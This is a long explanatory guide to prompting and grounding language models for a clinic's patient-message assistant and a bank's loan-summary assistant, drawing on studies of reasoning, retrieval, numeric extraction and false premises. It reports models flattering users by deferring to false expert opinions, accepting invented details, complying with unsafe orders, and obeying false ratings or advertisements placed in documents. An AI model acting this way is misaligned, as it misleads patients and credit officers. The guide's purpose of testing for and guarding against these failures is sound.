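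The published figures don't separate unfinished answers from bad reasoning, so the true effect of chain of thought on this model could be smaller than 5.7 points. The experiment does show that asking a model to reason can leave its answer unfinished if the token limit is too low. A patient-message assistant, for example, could use up its tokens on analysis and be cut off before it mentions calling an ambulance.

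### Models that reason without being told

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought without being asked, because developers train them on problems with checkable answers and reward them for correct answers. The user may see only a summary of this reasoning or none of it. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel) includes OpenAI's o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 among its examples of reasoning models.

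Telling a model to "think step by step" adds little if it already does so. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton business school report cited by Sadanandan and Behzadan, Meincke and colleagues argue that the instruction helps newer models less and can worsen their performance on some tasks. It now matters more which model is used, how much reasoning it is allowed and whether the token limit leaves room for the answer.

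More reasoning does not always improve accuracy either. Kopka and Feufel tested ten ChatGPT models on deciding how urgently a patient needs care, as a patient-message assistant must. The 45 test cases were symptom descriptions that real people had posted on a website where users ask doctors questions. Two physicians had classified each case as an emergency, as needing a non-urgent appointment or as suitable for care at home. With the same plain prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 64.0% without reasoning and 70.7% with it, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.8% without reasoning and 52.0% with it. A clinic that turned reasoning on after testing GPT-5.1 could have lost accuracy when it switched to GPT-5.2.

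### Prompts modelled on human decisions

Kopka and Feufel mainly wanted to test more specific reasoning instructions. They argued that "Think step by step" suits problems with complete information, but people deciding whether to see a doctor have to work from vague and incomplete symptoms. Psychologists who study decisions in such conditions have found that experts usually recognise a familiar kind of situation and check whether the obvious response would work, instead of comparing every option.

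One of the new prompts turned this into instructions. It asked the model whether the case matched a typical one, what people usually do in such a case, and what would happen if the patient did that. If the plan seemed likely to fail, the model had to change it and try again. The other prompt told the model to form an initial explanation of the symptoms, look for details that didn't fit and consider alternatives.

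The researchers ran each prompt ten times on every case with every model. Accuracy averaged 63.3% with the plain prompt, 67.6% with the prompt about typical cases and 66.7% with the prompt about competing explanations. Almost all of the improvement came from the 13 cases suitable for care at home. With the plain prompt, the models got only 13.4% of these right because they nearly always recommended seeing a doctor. The new prompts raised this to 29.8% and 24.6%, respectively.

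The improvement could save patients unnecessary appointments, but it may also carry a risk. With the plain prompt, the models classified both emergencies correctly in every run. The new prompts produced six misses in 400 runs, four of them from GPT-4.1. These misses are under-triage, which means advising patients to seek less urgent care than they need. Two emergencies are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, and Kopka and Feufel warn against drawing conclusions about safety. A clinic that allows almost no severe errors would need to test many more emergencies before using either prompt, even though both raised average accuracy.

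It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the psychology. The plain prompt asked only for a classification, while both new prompts also asked for written analysis. The study did not test a prompt that simply said "Think step by step", which would have separated the two effects. Some models that already reason improved too, which supports the psychological explanation. For example, o3 rose from 70.7% to 76.2% with the prompt about competing explanations. But neither version of GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, improved by more than about a point, and both still recommended care at home in almost none of the cases that suited it.

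### Few-shot examples

Examples can show a model things that are hard to describe, such as how much detail a credit officer wants in a summary. They also make the model more likely to produce text that resembles them, so it may copy features that the prompt writer didn't mean it to copy.

In the MedGemma experiment, adding three worked questions cut accuracy from 47.6% to 35.7%. With the examples, the model chose option A for 76% of the questions, up from 46% without them, although A was correct for only 32%. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model picked up accidental patterns from the examples. They also tried sets in which the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, but their accuracy table covers only the five main prompts, so it doesn't show whether a balanced set would have prevented the loss.

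Something similar could happen if a clinic includes three approved replies to patients in its prompt and all three end by suggesting a routine appointment. The model may end its other replies the same way, including one to a patient who needs an ambulance. A safer set would include replies to an urgent message, a routine one and one that needs no appointment.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also rearranged the answer options in four ways and found that the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average. It did so 36.1% of the time when only wrong options changed places and 72.9% of the time when every option moved by one position.

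Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on these figures. The model answered 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders, and its accuracy averaged 45.1%, close to the original 47.6%. In the rearrangement experiment, accuracy had fallen to between 20.2% and 27.3% whenever the correct option moved. The difference could have arisen if the researchers accidentally checked rearranged options against the old answer key, which would have marked correct answers as wrong, but the paper doesn't provide enough detail to confirm this. Agreement between orders was still only 70% in the four-order experiment, so a clinic that has a model choose from a list of urgency levels should test more than one order.

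The paper's advice about shortening documents needs similar care. The researchers gave the model parts of the research abstracts in PubMedQA:

| Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole abstract | 45.8% |
| Last half | 44.5% |
| Concluding sentences | 41.9% |
| No abstract | 34.5% |
| Introductory sentences | 28.9% |
| First half | 13.8% |

By the definitions in Sadanandan and Behzadan's methods section, the model did well when it had the last half of an abstract and badly when it had only the first. This makes sense, because an abstract usually gives its findings near the end. Yet Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend cutting text from the end, because they say the model relies on the opening. The very low score for the first half may be partly because a model that has read about a study's purpose but not its results has good reason to answer "maybe", which is the correct answer to only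 about one in nine PubMedQA questions. Software that shortens a hospital letter should therefore keep the findings and recommendations, wherever they appear.

In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues raised the scores of general-purpose models with a prompt that asked for a complete answer and included one worked example. The prompt came in versions for different answer lengths. The example may have helped, but the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from the example, the request for a complete answer, or both.

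The clinical search tools may have done worse with this prompt because they already have instructions from their vendors, which the extra text might have contradicted. The example might also have led the search towards irrelevant passages. Wu and colleagues did not test either explanation. The clinical tools still scored higher than the leading general-purpose models with every prompt, so the drop with this one is no reason to replace them. But a prompt that a hospital develops in a general chatbot may not improve a specialised product.

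A team can measure the effect of its examples by testing the same prompt with and without them. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, designed such a test for models that explained financial concepts to consumers. It compared a very basic prompt, a prompt with more context, and that same prompt with 20 reference examples added. Any difference between the last two would come from the examples. A lender could run a similar test, using a few past applications and the summaries its officers accepted as examples.

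### Ready-made prompt templates

Some organisations combine these techniques in a template that staff fill in for each task. One well-known template is CRISPE, whose letters usually stand for capacity and role, insight, statement, personality and experiment. The user gives the model a role, some background, a task and a style, then asks for several versions of the answer.

A benchmark published under the name hirbis compared four prompts: CRISPE, a template called ACTFIT, a prompt with examples, and a plain baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to classify life insurance risks or divide money between investments in 60 simulated cases. There were 2,160 requests, or three for each combination of case, model and prompt.

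ACTFIT scored 67.0%, compared with 44.9% for the baseline and 41.1% for CRISPE. With CRISPE, 49.1% of answers also contained hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. The best combination, GPT-4.1 with ACTFIT, scored 81.7% with no hallucinations. The two automated graders that scored the answers agreed closely with each other, and they agreed well with people on a sample of 98 answers.

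These averages combine two tasks with very different results. ACTFIT raised accuracy by 46.1 points on the investment cases but by only 22.1 points overall. If half of the cases concerned investments, accuracy on the insurance cases must have fallen by about two points. A lender's work is more like classifying insurance applicants than choosing investments, so a bank should not expect to gain 22 points by adopting ACTFIT.

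The benchmark's abstract doesn't identify the designer of the winning template, ACTFIT, or give its wording. If the same people wrote the template and the test, they may have unintentionally fitted the template to these cases or to the graders' rules. They would also have had to fill in the CRISPE template themselves, and someone more familiar with it might have written a better prompt. A fairer comparison would have independent staff fill in both templates and try them on new cases. Until then, the most useful finding for a bank is that a popular template can do slightly worse than a plain request.

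### Rewriting the two assistants' instructions

The evidence favours starting with a clear description of the task and adding other techniques only where they address a known error. For the patient-message assistant, the clinic could replace its first prompt with this:

> Draft a reply to the patient's message. A clinician will check the draft before sending it. First, list for the clinician every symptom in the message that could need emergency or same-day care. If you list any, begin the reply by telling the patient what care to get and how soon. Include every action the patient needs to take, and the signs that mean they should get help sooner. Write plainly and politely. Do not play down a symptom to reassure the patient.

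Each instruction has a specific purpose:

| Instruction | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Draft a reply for a clinician to check | This gives the model the facts that "You are a helpful doctor" left out, and avoids a role that might change its errors. |
| List urgent symptoms first | The advice can then depend on the list, and the clinician can compare the list with the patient's message. |
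| Begin with urgent advice | The most serious error on the clinic's list was failing to tell a patient with a tight chest to call emergency services. |
| Include every necessary action | This targets omissions, the most common severe errors in NOHARM. |
| Write politely without playing down symptoms | This replaces the first prompt's risky request for a "reassuring" reply. |

Asking the model to list the symptoms is useful even if the model reasons by itself, because the clinician may not be able to see that reasoning. This instruction is also more specific than "Think step by step", so the clinic can check whether the model has followed it. The clinic should set the token limit high enough for both the list and the reply.

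The bank could rewrite the loan assistant's instructions like this:

> Summarise this loan application for a credit officer, who will decide whether to approve it. Report the applicant's monthly income before tax, every debt, every missed payment and every required document that is missing. List each debt once, even if it appears in several documents. Describe what the documents show. Do not say whether the applicant is a good risk.

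The opening line replaces "You are an expert loan officer" with a statement of the summary's purpose and reader. The list of items replaces "Keep it short" and specifies whether income means pay before or after tax. The line about listing each debt once is meant to prevent double counting, which is on the bank's list of severe errors. The last line leaves the judgement to the credit officer, so the model no longer answers the question where a role could have influenced its answer most.

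The bank doesn't need to describe itself as a cautious lender in the prompt, because the officer reading the summary already knows its policy on risk. Asaad and colleagues' results suggest that describing caution as the reader's preference would affect the summary less than giving the model a cautious role, but would probably still have some effect.

Neither prompt contains examples yet. If officers find the summaries from the first tests hard to use, the bank could add two past applications as examples, one with a clean record and one with a missed payment, and repeat the tests. It should keep the examples only if the summaries improve without leaving out more debts or missed payments.

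## Supplying the evidence and the arithmetic

The rewritten prompts tell the two assistants what to report, but they contain no facts about any patient or applicant. If a patient asks whether her latest kidney test was normal and the prompt doesn't include the result, the model may give a typical result that is wrong for her, even if the prompt says "Be accurate".

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, measured how often three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, filled such gaps when summarising financial texts. When the text contained no absolute amounts, the original version invented a sum of money in 0.8% of summaries, while two versions with extra training on financial material did so in 90–100%. Some invented amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. Training that included arithmetic problems made the inventions more common.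 These rates come from one small model and don't carry over to current large ones, but they give banks a reason to test a model sold as a finance specialist before trusting its figures.

The simplest remedy is to paste the facts into the prompt. This works for a medication list, a set of payslips or a short lending policy. For a large collection, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's filings, organisations use RAG, which selects a few passages for each request.

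### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a patient with kidney disease writes, "Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" The clinic's software has split its several hundred advice sheets into passages of a few hundred words. The sheet on joint pain recommends ibuprofen in one passage and warns people with kidney disease in the next. If the model receives only the first passage, it may recommend a drug that is dangerous for this patient. Splitting at headings and letting neighbouring passages overlap keeps more warnings with the advice they qualify. MedGemma did poorly when given only the first half of a research abstract, which shows how much a badly placed cut can matter.

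When the message arrives, the software searches for related passages. Many systems convert the message and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and then pick the closest matches. This patient didn't mention her kidneys, so the search may miss the sheet on kidney disease, and nothing in the prompt would indicate that it was missing. The clinic can reduce this risk by adding the diagnoses and medicines in her record to the search.

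The software ranks the matches by similarity and keeps the best few. This ranking doesn't account for whether a guideline is still in force, so a sheet the clinic withdrew in 2019 can rank above its replacement. Removing withdrawn sheets from the collection is safer than relying on the model to account for their dates.

Next, the software inserts the chosen passages into the prompt, ideally with their titles and dates. Two current passages may still conflict. One might allow ibuprofen for a few days while another forbids it for anyone with kidney disease. Unless the prompt includes instructions for such conflicts, the model may follow either passage or blend them. It may also answer from its training instead of the passages.

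Finally, the model cites its sources. A citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the claim, a mistake human writers also make. Panda (2026) states in *FINVERBENCH* that top models fell from 95.6% accuracy on simple lookups to near 0% on calculations with several variables, citing *FAITH* by Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025). *FAITH* does contain the figure 95.6%, but as the overall score of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 97.0% on lookups and 80% on the hardest calculations. Software that checked only whether the source existed, or whether the number appeared in it, would have accepted this citation, so a proper check has to compare the whole claim with the passage.

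### How much supplied guidelines help clinicians

*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies covering 3,845 patients. A tumour board is a meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. In one study, the model Claude 2 was 86% accurate by itself and 89% accurate as part of a chatbot that supplied guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres.

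Konzmann and colleagues describe the gains from adding guidelines as substantial, but they also compare the chatbot with GPT-4, a different model, which scored 78%. Adding the guidelines to the same model raised its score by only three points. Claude 2 had probably learned much of these well-known guidelines in training. A clinic's own advice sheets or a bank's lending policy are less likely to have been in the training data, so supplying them should help more, although this comparison doesn't test that.

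Results were better on the narrower task of checking whether a treatment followed a guideline. Accuracy reached 100% in the best case when the system supplied the guideline's text. The clinical search tools in NOHARM had low rates of potential severe harm, which also suggests that retrieval helps, but those products differ from general chatbots in other ways.

The quality of the studies limits what a clinic can conclude from the review. Only four of the 31 studies separated minor disagreements from clinically serious ones, so a three-point gain could consist of trivial corrections or of prevented injuries. Only eight hid from the assessors whether a recommendation came from the model or the doctors.

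A guideline also can't make up for missing facts about the patient. Some studies gave models free-text case descriptions that left out essential details, such as whether a woman with breast cancer had been through the menopause, and the models didn't notice the omissions. In another study, models often disagreed with the doctors because the prompt did not mention the patient's frailty or the treatments available locally. The patient-message assistant therefore needs the relevant parts of the patient's record as well as the advice sheets.

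### When the accompanying text is misleading

Supplying more text can also make answers worse. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that read both images and text. They used 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half showing exactly one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. The models received each X-ray with the patient's written report and had to decide whether the X-ray was abnormal.

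The researchers then replaced each report with one from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. In a separate test, they kept the report and swapped the X-ray, but still scored answers against the original diagnosis.

| Material supplied | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and report | 83% | 83% |
| Correct X-ray, conflicting report | 18% | 17% |
| Conflicting X-ray, original report | 82% | 82% |
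| Report alone | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |

Guessing would score 50%, so scores of 17% and 18% mean the models usually followed the wrong patient's report. With the wrong X-ray, accuracy against the original diagnosis fell by only a point, because the answers still followed the text. Adding the correct X-ray to the report gave these two models no measurable benefit.

Restrepo and colleagues also tried telling the models to prioritize the image over the report, which made no meaningful difference. A hospital therefore can't rely on an instruction to protect it from a misfiled report. Its software should check each document's date and the patient's identity before adding the document to the prompt.

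Unrelated history reduced accuracy less in the leading models. The researchers added up to five invented earlier reports, including a brain scan, a knee X-ray and a contradictory chest X-ray. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, but the older open model LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%. The experiment used yes-or-no questions about X-rays, so it doesn't measure the error rate of an assistant that reads only text.

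### Why numbers need separate treatment

A model generates digits the same way it generates words, so an incorrect debt total can look as plausible as the correct one. A single wrong digit can move an applicant across a lending limit. The model also has to find the right line, year and unit, apply the right formula for the ratio, and compare the result with the right limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested several of these steps by hiding numbers in the annual reports of 453 large American companies. Models had to recover each number from the report's tables and nearby text. Some numbers were in a single table cell, while models had to calculate others from three or more measures.

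| Model | All questions | Lookups | Three or more measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 45.6% | 45.3% | 0% |

The last column is based on only ten questions. On eight similar questions in a pilot, Gemini scored 75% and Claude 37.5%. The researchers also kept only questions that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 all judged answerable, which may have favoured those three.

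One question was about a fund that bought a 90% interest in a venture, which in turn bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. Gemini used a table to work out that the property carried $39.7 million of debt, subtracted this from the price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million, which gave the correct answer of $20.2 million. The other two models multiplied correctly but started with the wrong figure.

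Newer models handle long calculations much better. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 205 invented problems in financial risk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra solved 88.2%. Of the 30 problems that linked several calculations, they solved 28 and 27 respectively.

Some of the remaining errors came after the arithmetic. In one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly calculated a 23.62% chance of default under stressed conditions, which exceeded a 15% monitoring limit. But it then compared the limit with an earlier estimate of 13.39% and reported no breach.

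Performance also depends on the kind of file and the model's settings. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test on financial spreadsheets, switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 57.7% to 80.4%, but the model produced about 11 times as much output. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 82.4%. On the professional workbooks in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon had the best result but passed only 38.3% of attempts. A bank can't assume that a model that scores well on self-contained problems will handle the bank's own files well.

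### Supplying the formula

A prompt can remove one source of error by giving the formula for each measure. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to calculate financial measures from companies' full statements, with and without the formula in the prompt. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 64.9% on single values and from 70.7% to 38.2% on tables. A table counted as correct only if every value was right, which helps explain why scores were lower on tables.

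For example, a bank might want a self-employed applicant's income over the latest twelve months. The applicant earned $60,000 in 2025, including $28,000 in the first half, and $34,000 in the first half of 2026. The formula is the last full year plus this year to date, minus the same part of last year, which gives $60,000 + $34,000 − $28,000 = $66,000. If the prompt doesn't include the formula, a model might report the $60,000 from the last full year or double the latest half-year to get $68,000.

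Even with the formula, Gemini got about a fifth of the single values wrong. Tong and colleagues produced their reference answers with a program that extracted the required figures and did the arithmetic, and experts then checked the results. A bank can divide the work in a similar way.

### Leaving the calculation to code

In this arrangement, the model reads the documents and fills in named fields, such as "gross pay" and "pay period". Ordinary code then converts the amounts, calculates the ratio and compares it with the limit. Some systems let the model write new code for each request, but that code can contain the wrong formula. A fixed, tested program is safer for a ratio that a bank calculates on every application.

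Code can also check figures for consistency, but only where someone has specified a rule. Panda tested this with the accounts of 43 large American companies, inserting one error at a time. A program checked 15 relationships that held exactly in the original accounts, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors. With the list expanded to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts.

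Language models had a similar problem when Panda gave them a checklist of relationships to examine. Nine of 14 models flagged 95–100% of the correct accounts as wrong. The simplified accounts left out some items, so the visible figures often didn't add up to the totals. For example, GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with current assets of $35.0 billion, although the difference was assets that the accounts didn't list.

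Claude Sonnet 4 did much better, catching all 62 errors in the comparison without a false alarm. But some of the inserted errors were easy to spot because they had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole numbers. When Panda rounded them, the model caught only 79%. A bank that asks a model to check its files should therefore test it on realistic errors and on correct files, and tell it which lists are incomplete.

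### Finding unsupported answers

Software can search the source documents for every number in a draft. For other statements, a second model can compare each sentence with the passage it cites, although that model can also be wrong. It is also common to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

However, a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that its answer is correct. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three small models about 6,100 questions on company filings, and they got 30–40% wrong. Wang then had the models answer each question eight more times. When all eight repeats agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong 15–23% of the time.

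Wang then looked for signs of error inside the models. As a model writes, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers for each token, known as its internal states. Wang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell wrong answers from right ones by patterns in these numbers. For the model Qwen3-8B, Wang took the answers that were the same every time and paired wrong ones with right ones. The probe rated the wrong answer as more suspect in 77% of pairs, compared with 62% for the best single signal from the model's output and 50% for guessing.

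If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe rated most suspicious, they would see 45% of its errors. Choosing the 20% by asking the model whether its own answers were true would find 37%, and choosing at random would find 20%. Out of 100 answers, about 30 would be wrong, and reviewers using the probe would see 13 or 14 of those. The other 80 would go out unchecked with 16 or 17 errors, an error rate of about 21%.

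That is far too high for loan files, though a more accurate model would start with fewer errors. The probe also needs access to the model's internal states, which a bank using a vendor's model usually doesn't have. Wang found that the probe worked poorly on a different set of financial questions without retraining.

Of the wrong answers that were the same in every run, 38–53% used the right figures but miscalculated the result. Another 27–38% left out a figure the calculation needed, for example because the model had read the wrong year. Using a fixed program for the arithmetic would address the first group, but it would still give a wrong answer if it were given the wrong year's figure.

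### Evidence rules for the two assistants

The clinic could add these lines to the patient-message assistant's prompt:

> Take facts about the patient only from the supplied record and the patient's message. Base medical advice on the supplied advice sheets. In a note to the clinician, cite the title, date and section of the sheet that supports each piece of advice. If two documents conflict, quote both in the note. List any fact you needed but could not find. Include emergency advice whenever a symptom calls for it, even if no sheet covers that symptom.

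Without the last line, a strict rule to use only the sheets could cause an error of omission. If the search missed the sheet on chest pain, the model might leave out the instruction to call an ambulance. The clinic should also paste its list of emergency symptoms into every prompt, so that the model has the list even if the search misses a sheet.

The bank could add these lines to the loan assistant's prompt:

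> For every income and debt, copy the amount exactly as printed and give its pay or payment period, document, page and line label. Include the lender and account number for each debt. If documents give different amounts for the same item, report both. Write "not found" for a missing amount. Do not add, convert or estimate amounts.

### Working one loan ratio

The bank defines the debt-to-income ratio as monthly debt payments, including the proposed mortgage, divided by monthly income before tax. Its limit is 40%. For one invented applicant, the model extracts these figures:

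| Item | Amount as printed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $2,400 every two weeks | Payslip, page 1 |
| Proposed mortgage | $1,394 a month | Application, page 3 |
| Car loan | $256 a month | Credit report, page 2, and bank statement, page 1 |
| Student loan | $240 a month | Credit report, page 2 |
| Credit card minimum | $90 a month | Credit report, page 3 |

The program first looks for each amount beside its label on the cited page, because a page may list pay both before and after tax. It then matches the two car loan entries by lender and account number so that it counts the loan only once.

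A year has 26 two-week pay periods, so monthly income is $2,400 × 26 ÷ 12 = $5,200. Monthly debts are $1,394 + $256 + $240 + $90 = $1,980. The ratio is $1,980 ÷ $5,200, or 38.1%, which is within the limit. The credit officer receives this result with the two totals and a link to each source line.

Counting the car loan twice would have given 43.0%, and assuming the applicant was paid twice a month, or 24 times a year, would have given 41.3%. Either mistake would have wrongly put the applicant over the limit.

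If the model left out the student loan, the ratio would fall to 33.5%, and every figure in the summary would still match its source. So the program must also check the model's list against every open account on the credit report, and hold the summary for the officer if any account is missing.

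## Instructing the model to doubt, ask and decline

The checks on the loan file can catch a debt that the model leaves out, but they rely on complete documents and a request that makes sense. Real messages and files often contain errors or gaps. A patient may misremember a diagnosis, or a payslip may show an amount but no pay period. Sometimes the file doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

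A prompt can tell the model to challenge a false premise, ask for a missing fact, or abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Such instructions help, but less than the people who write them might expect, and they cause other problems when the model follows them too often.

### Invented details and unsafe orders

A false premise is a mistaken assumption inside a question, such as when a patient asks what to eat while recovering from an illness that doesn't exist. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how six models respond to false premises. They prepared 300 invented patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or illness, and had physicians check them. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail.

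The models accepted a false detail in 66% of answers on average. A cautionary prompt cut the average to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which makes sense if the most probable answer already accepts the false detail.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a one-line reminder to the model that the information might be inaccurate. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said there that the reminder cut errors nearly in half. The average error rate across models fell by only a third, while GPT-4o's fell by more than half, so a clinic can't assume that the reminder will help its own model as much as it helped GPT-4o.

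Accepting 44% of false premises would cause trouble even if they were rare. If one in 100 of the clinic's 10,000 messages a year contained a false premise, the model would accept about 44 of them. If only a quarter of those led to severe errors, the clinic would exceed its limit of ten severe errors in its drafts.

A request can be illogical even when every term in it is real. For example, it makes no sense to ask for a letter that warns patients against paracetamol and recommends acetaminophen, because they are the same drug. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on illogical drug requests, and *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* reports that the models' initial compliance approached 100%.

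A model may also comply when a clinician gives it an unsafe order. Researchers led by Mount Sinai gave 20 models 601 cases that required a choice between safe and potentially harmful actions, often under social pressure to choose the harmful one. Their preprint, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, describes a brief added cue, "verify or escalate if unsafe". Such reminders lowered the rate of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved, according to *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026).

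Unlike a plain warning, this cue gives the model something else to do. The experiment didn't compare the two, so it can't show that the alternative made the difference, but a prompt that forbids an action should at least specify what to do instead. Results also varied when the researchers repeated a case ten times under the same conditions. The model gave the same category of response all ten times in 80.4% of these groups of runs. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices, so one safe answer in a trial run is weak evidence that the cue works.

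### Claims that come with a memory or an expert

People often attribute a mistaken belief to a source, which can make the model more likely to accept it. *Evaluating the Impact of Authoritative and Subjective Cues* tested five models on where a Canadian guideline places the drug aripiprazole in its recommended order of treatments. Every answer was correct when the question was neutral. Accuracy fell to 45% when the user gave a wrong answer from memory, and to 1% when the user attributed the wrong answer to an authority, such as a teacher.

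All 250 runs concerned a single question about one drug. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, identifies the five models as GPT-4o, o3 and three versions of Gemini 2.5, which means they came from only two companies, OpenAI and Google. The experiment shows how badly a model can fail on a question it otherwise answers correctly every time, but not how often that happens across medicine.

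*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested newer models on a wider set of cases for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers wrote 200 diagnostic cases about the mouth and jaw, half with an image, and presented each in three versions. The first was neutral and gave only the case. The second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

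| Model | Neutral accuracy | Accuracy with a false specialist opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all five models | 58.8% | 35.5% |

The other three models were ChatGPT-5.3, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five were less accurate with either cue, and the specialist's opinion lowered accuracy more. Gemini went from the most accurate model to one of the less accurate, so a clinic that chose it for its neutral score could have made a poor choice for messages that contain other people's opinions.

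Part of this deference may be reasonable. A specialist who has examined a patient is usually a better guide than a model that gets 59% of cases right, and the wrong diagnoses that Geduk and colleagues chose shared features with the right ones. The specialist was wrong in all of their cases, but specialists in real clinics are mostly right, so a model told to ignore them might become less accurate there. The model would be more useful if it reported that the specialist's opinion conflicts with the findings and left the clinician to decide.

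The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and asked each question once, in Turkish, so other settings might give different results. Estimates of sycophancy also vary widely. Geduk and colleagues cite a preprint that found a rate of 7.1% in five leading models across 200 clinical scenarios, with the highest rates for users who seemed vulnerable, such as a medical student, rather than for authorities. They also cite an earlier test, SycEval, that found a rate of 58.19% on medical and mathematical tasks. These tests applied different kinds of pressure and counted sycophancy differently, so none of the rates can replace a test on the clinic's own messages.

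Mistaken claims can also come from the medical record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine models and more than a million prompts. In the study, models repeated false medical claims that researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes. The patient-message assistant's rule to take facts from the record would not protect it from errors in the record.

### An analyst's rating in a financial report

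In finance, the document that the model has to assess often contains an opinion. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 stock analysts' reports, each of which opens with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. They told models to act as an investor, analyse the report logically and give their "own investment rating". They gave each model the report with the analyst's rating, without it, and with a false rating in its place.

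| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating removed | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Agrees with false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

Some agreement with the false rating could be coincidence. With no rating in the report, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst 12.6% of the time, so it could have matched a false rating by chance in at most 12.6% of reports. The other 21 percentage points of its agreement must come from the false rating. For Gemma 7B, the limit is 12.4%, so chance could explain all of its agreement.

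Hu and Zhao also used the shares' later returns to check whether independent ratings were more accurate. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, and so were most models that saw their ratings. Deleting every sentence with strongly opinionated words raised GPT-4's accuracy to 35.9% and GPT-5's to 34.2%. However, 40% of the shares belonged in the neutral category, so a program that answered "neutral" every time would have been more accurate than all of them. The study is good evidence that a stated opinion influences a model, but it doesn't show that a model's share ratings are useful once the opinion is removed.

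Labelling the source of an opinion may not be enough to stop it from influencing a model's answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. More generally, text inside a supplied document can override the organisation's instructions.

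A loan file may include a letter from a mortgage broker who calls the applicant "very low risk". The instruction to give an independent rating did not stop GPT-5 from following false remarks of this kind. Leaving the letter out of the prompt and having the software pass it straight to the credit officer is therefore safer than telling the model to disregard such remarks. If the summary needs facts from the letter, such as a change of employer, the bank can ask the broker to supply them on a form.

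### Asking for a missing fact

A model that lacks a fact can guess, give advice that covers every possibility, or ask for it. Many benchmarks don't allow clarifying questions, so a high score is little evidence that a model will ask when it should.

*Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of answers to patients with diabetic kidney disease, recommends that models ask for the relevant clinical details when a request concerns medicines, laboratory changes, diet, fluid intake or referrals, and answer cautiously if they can't get them. The study also concludes that general disclaimers are unlikely to prevent harmful omissions. For example, a patient told only to "consult your doctor" would not learn that she should stop taking a tablet while she is vomiting.

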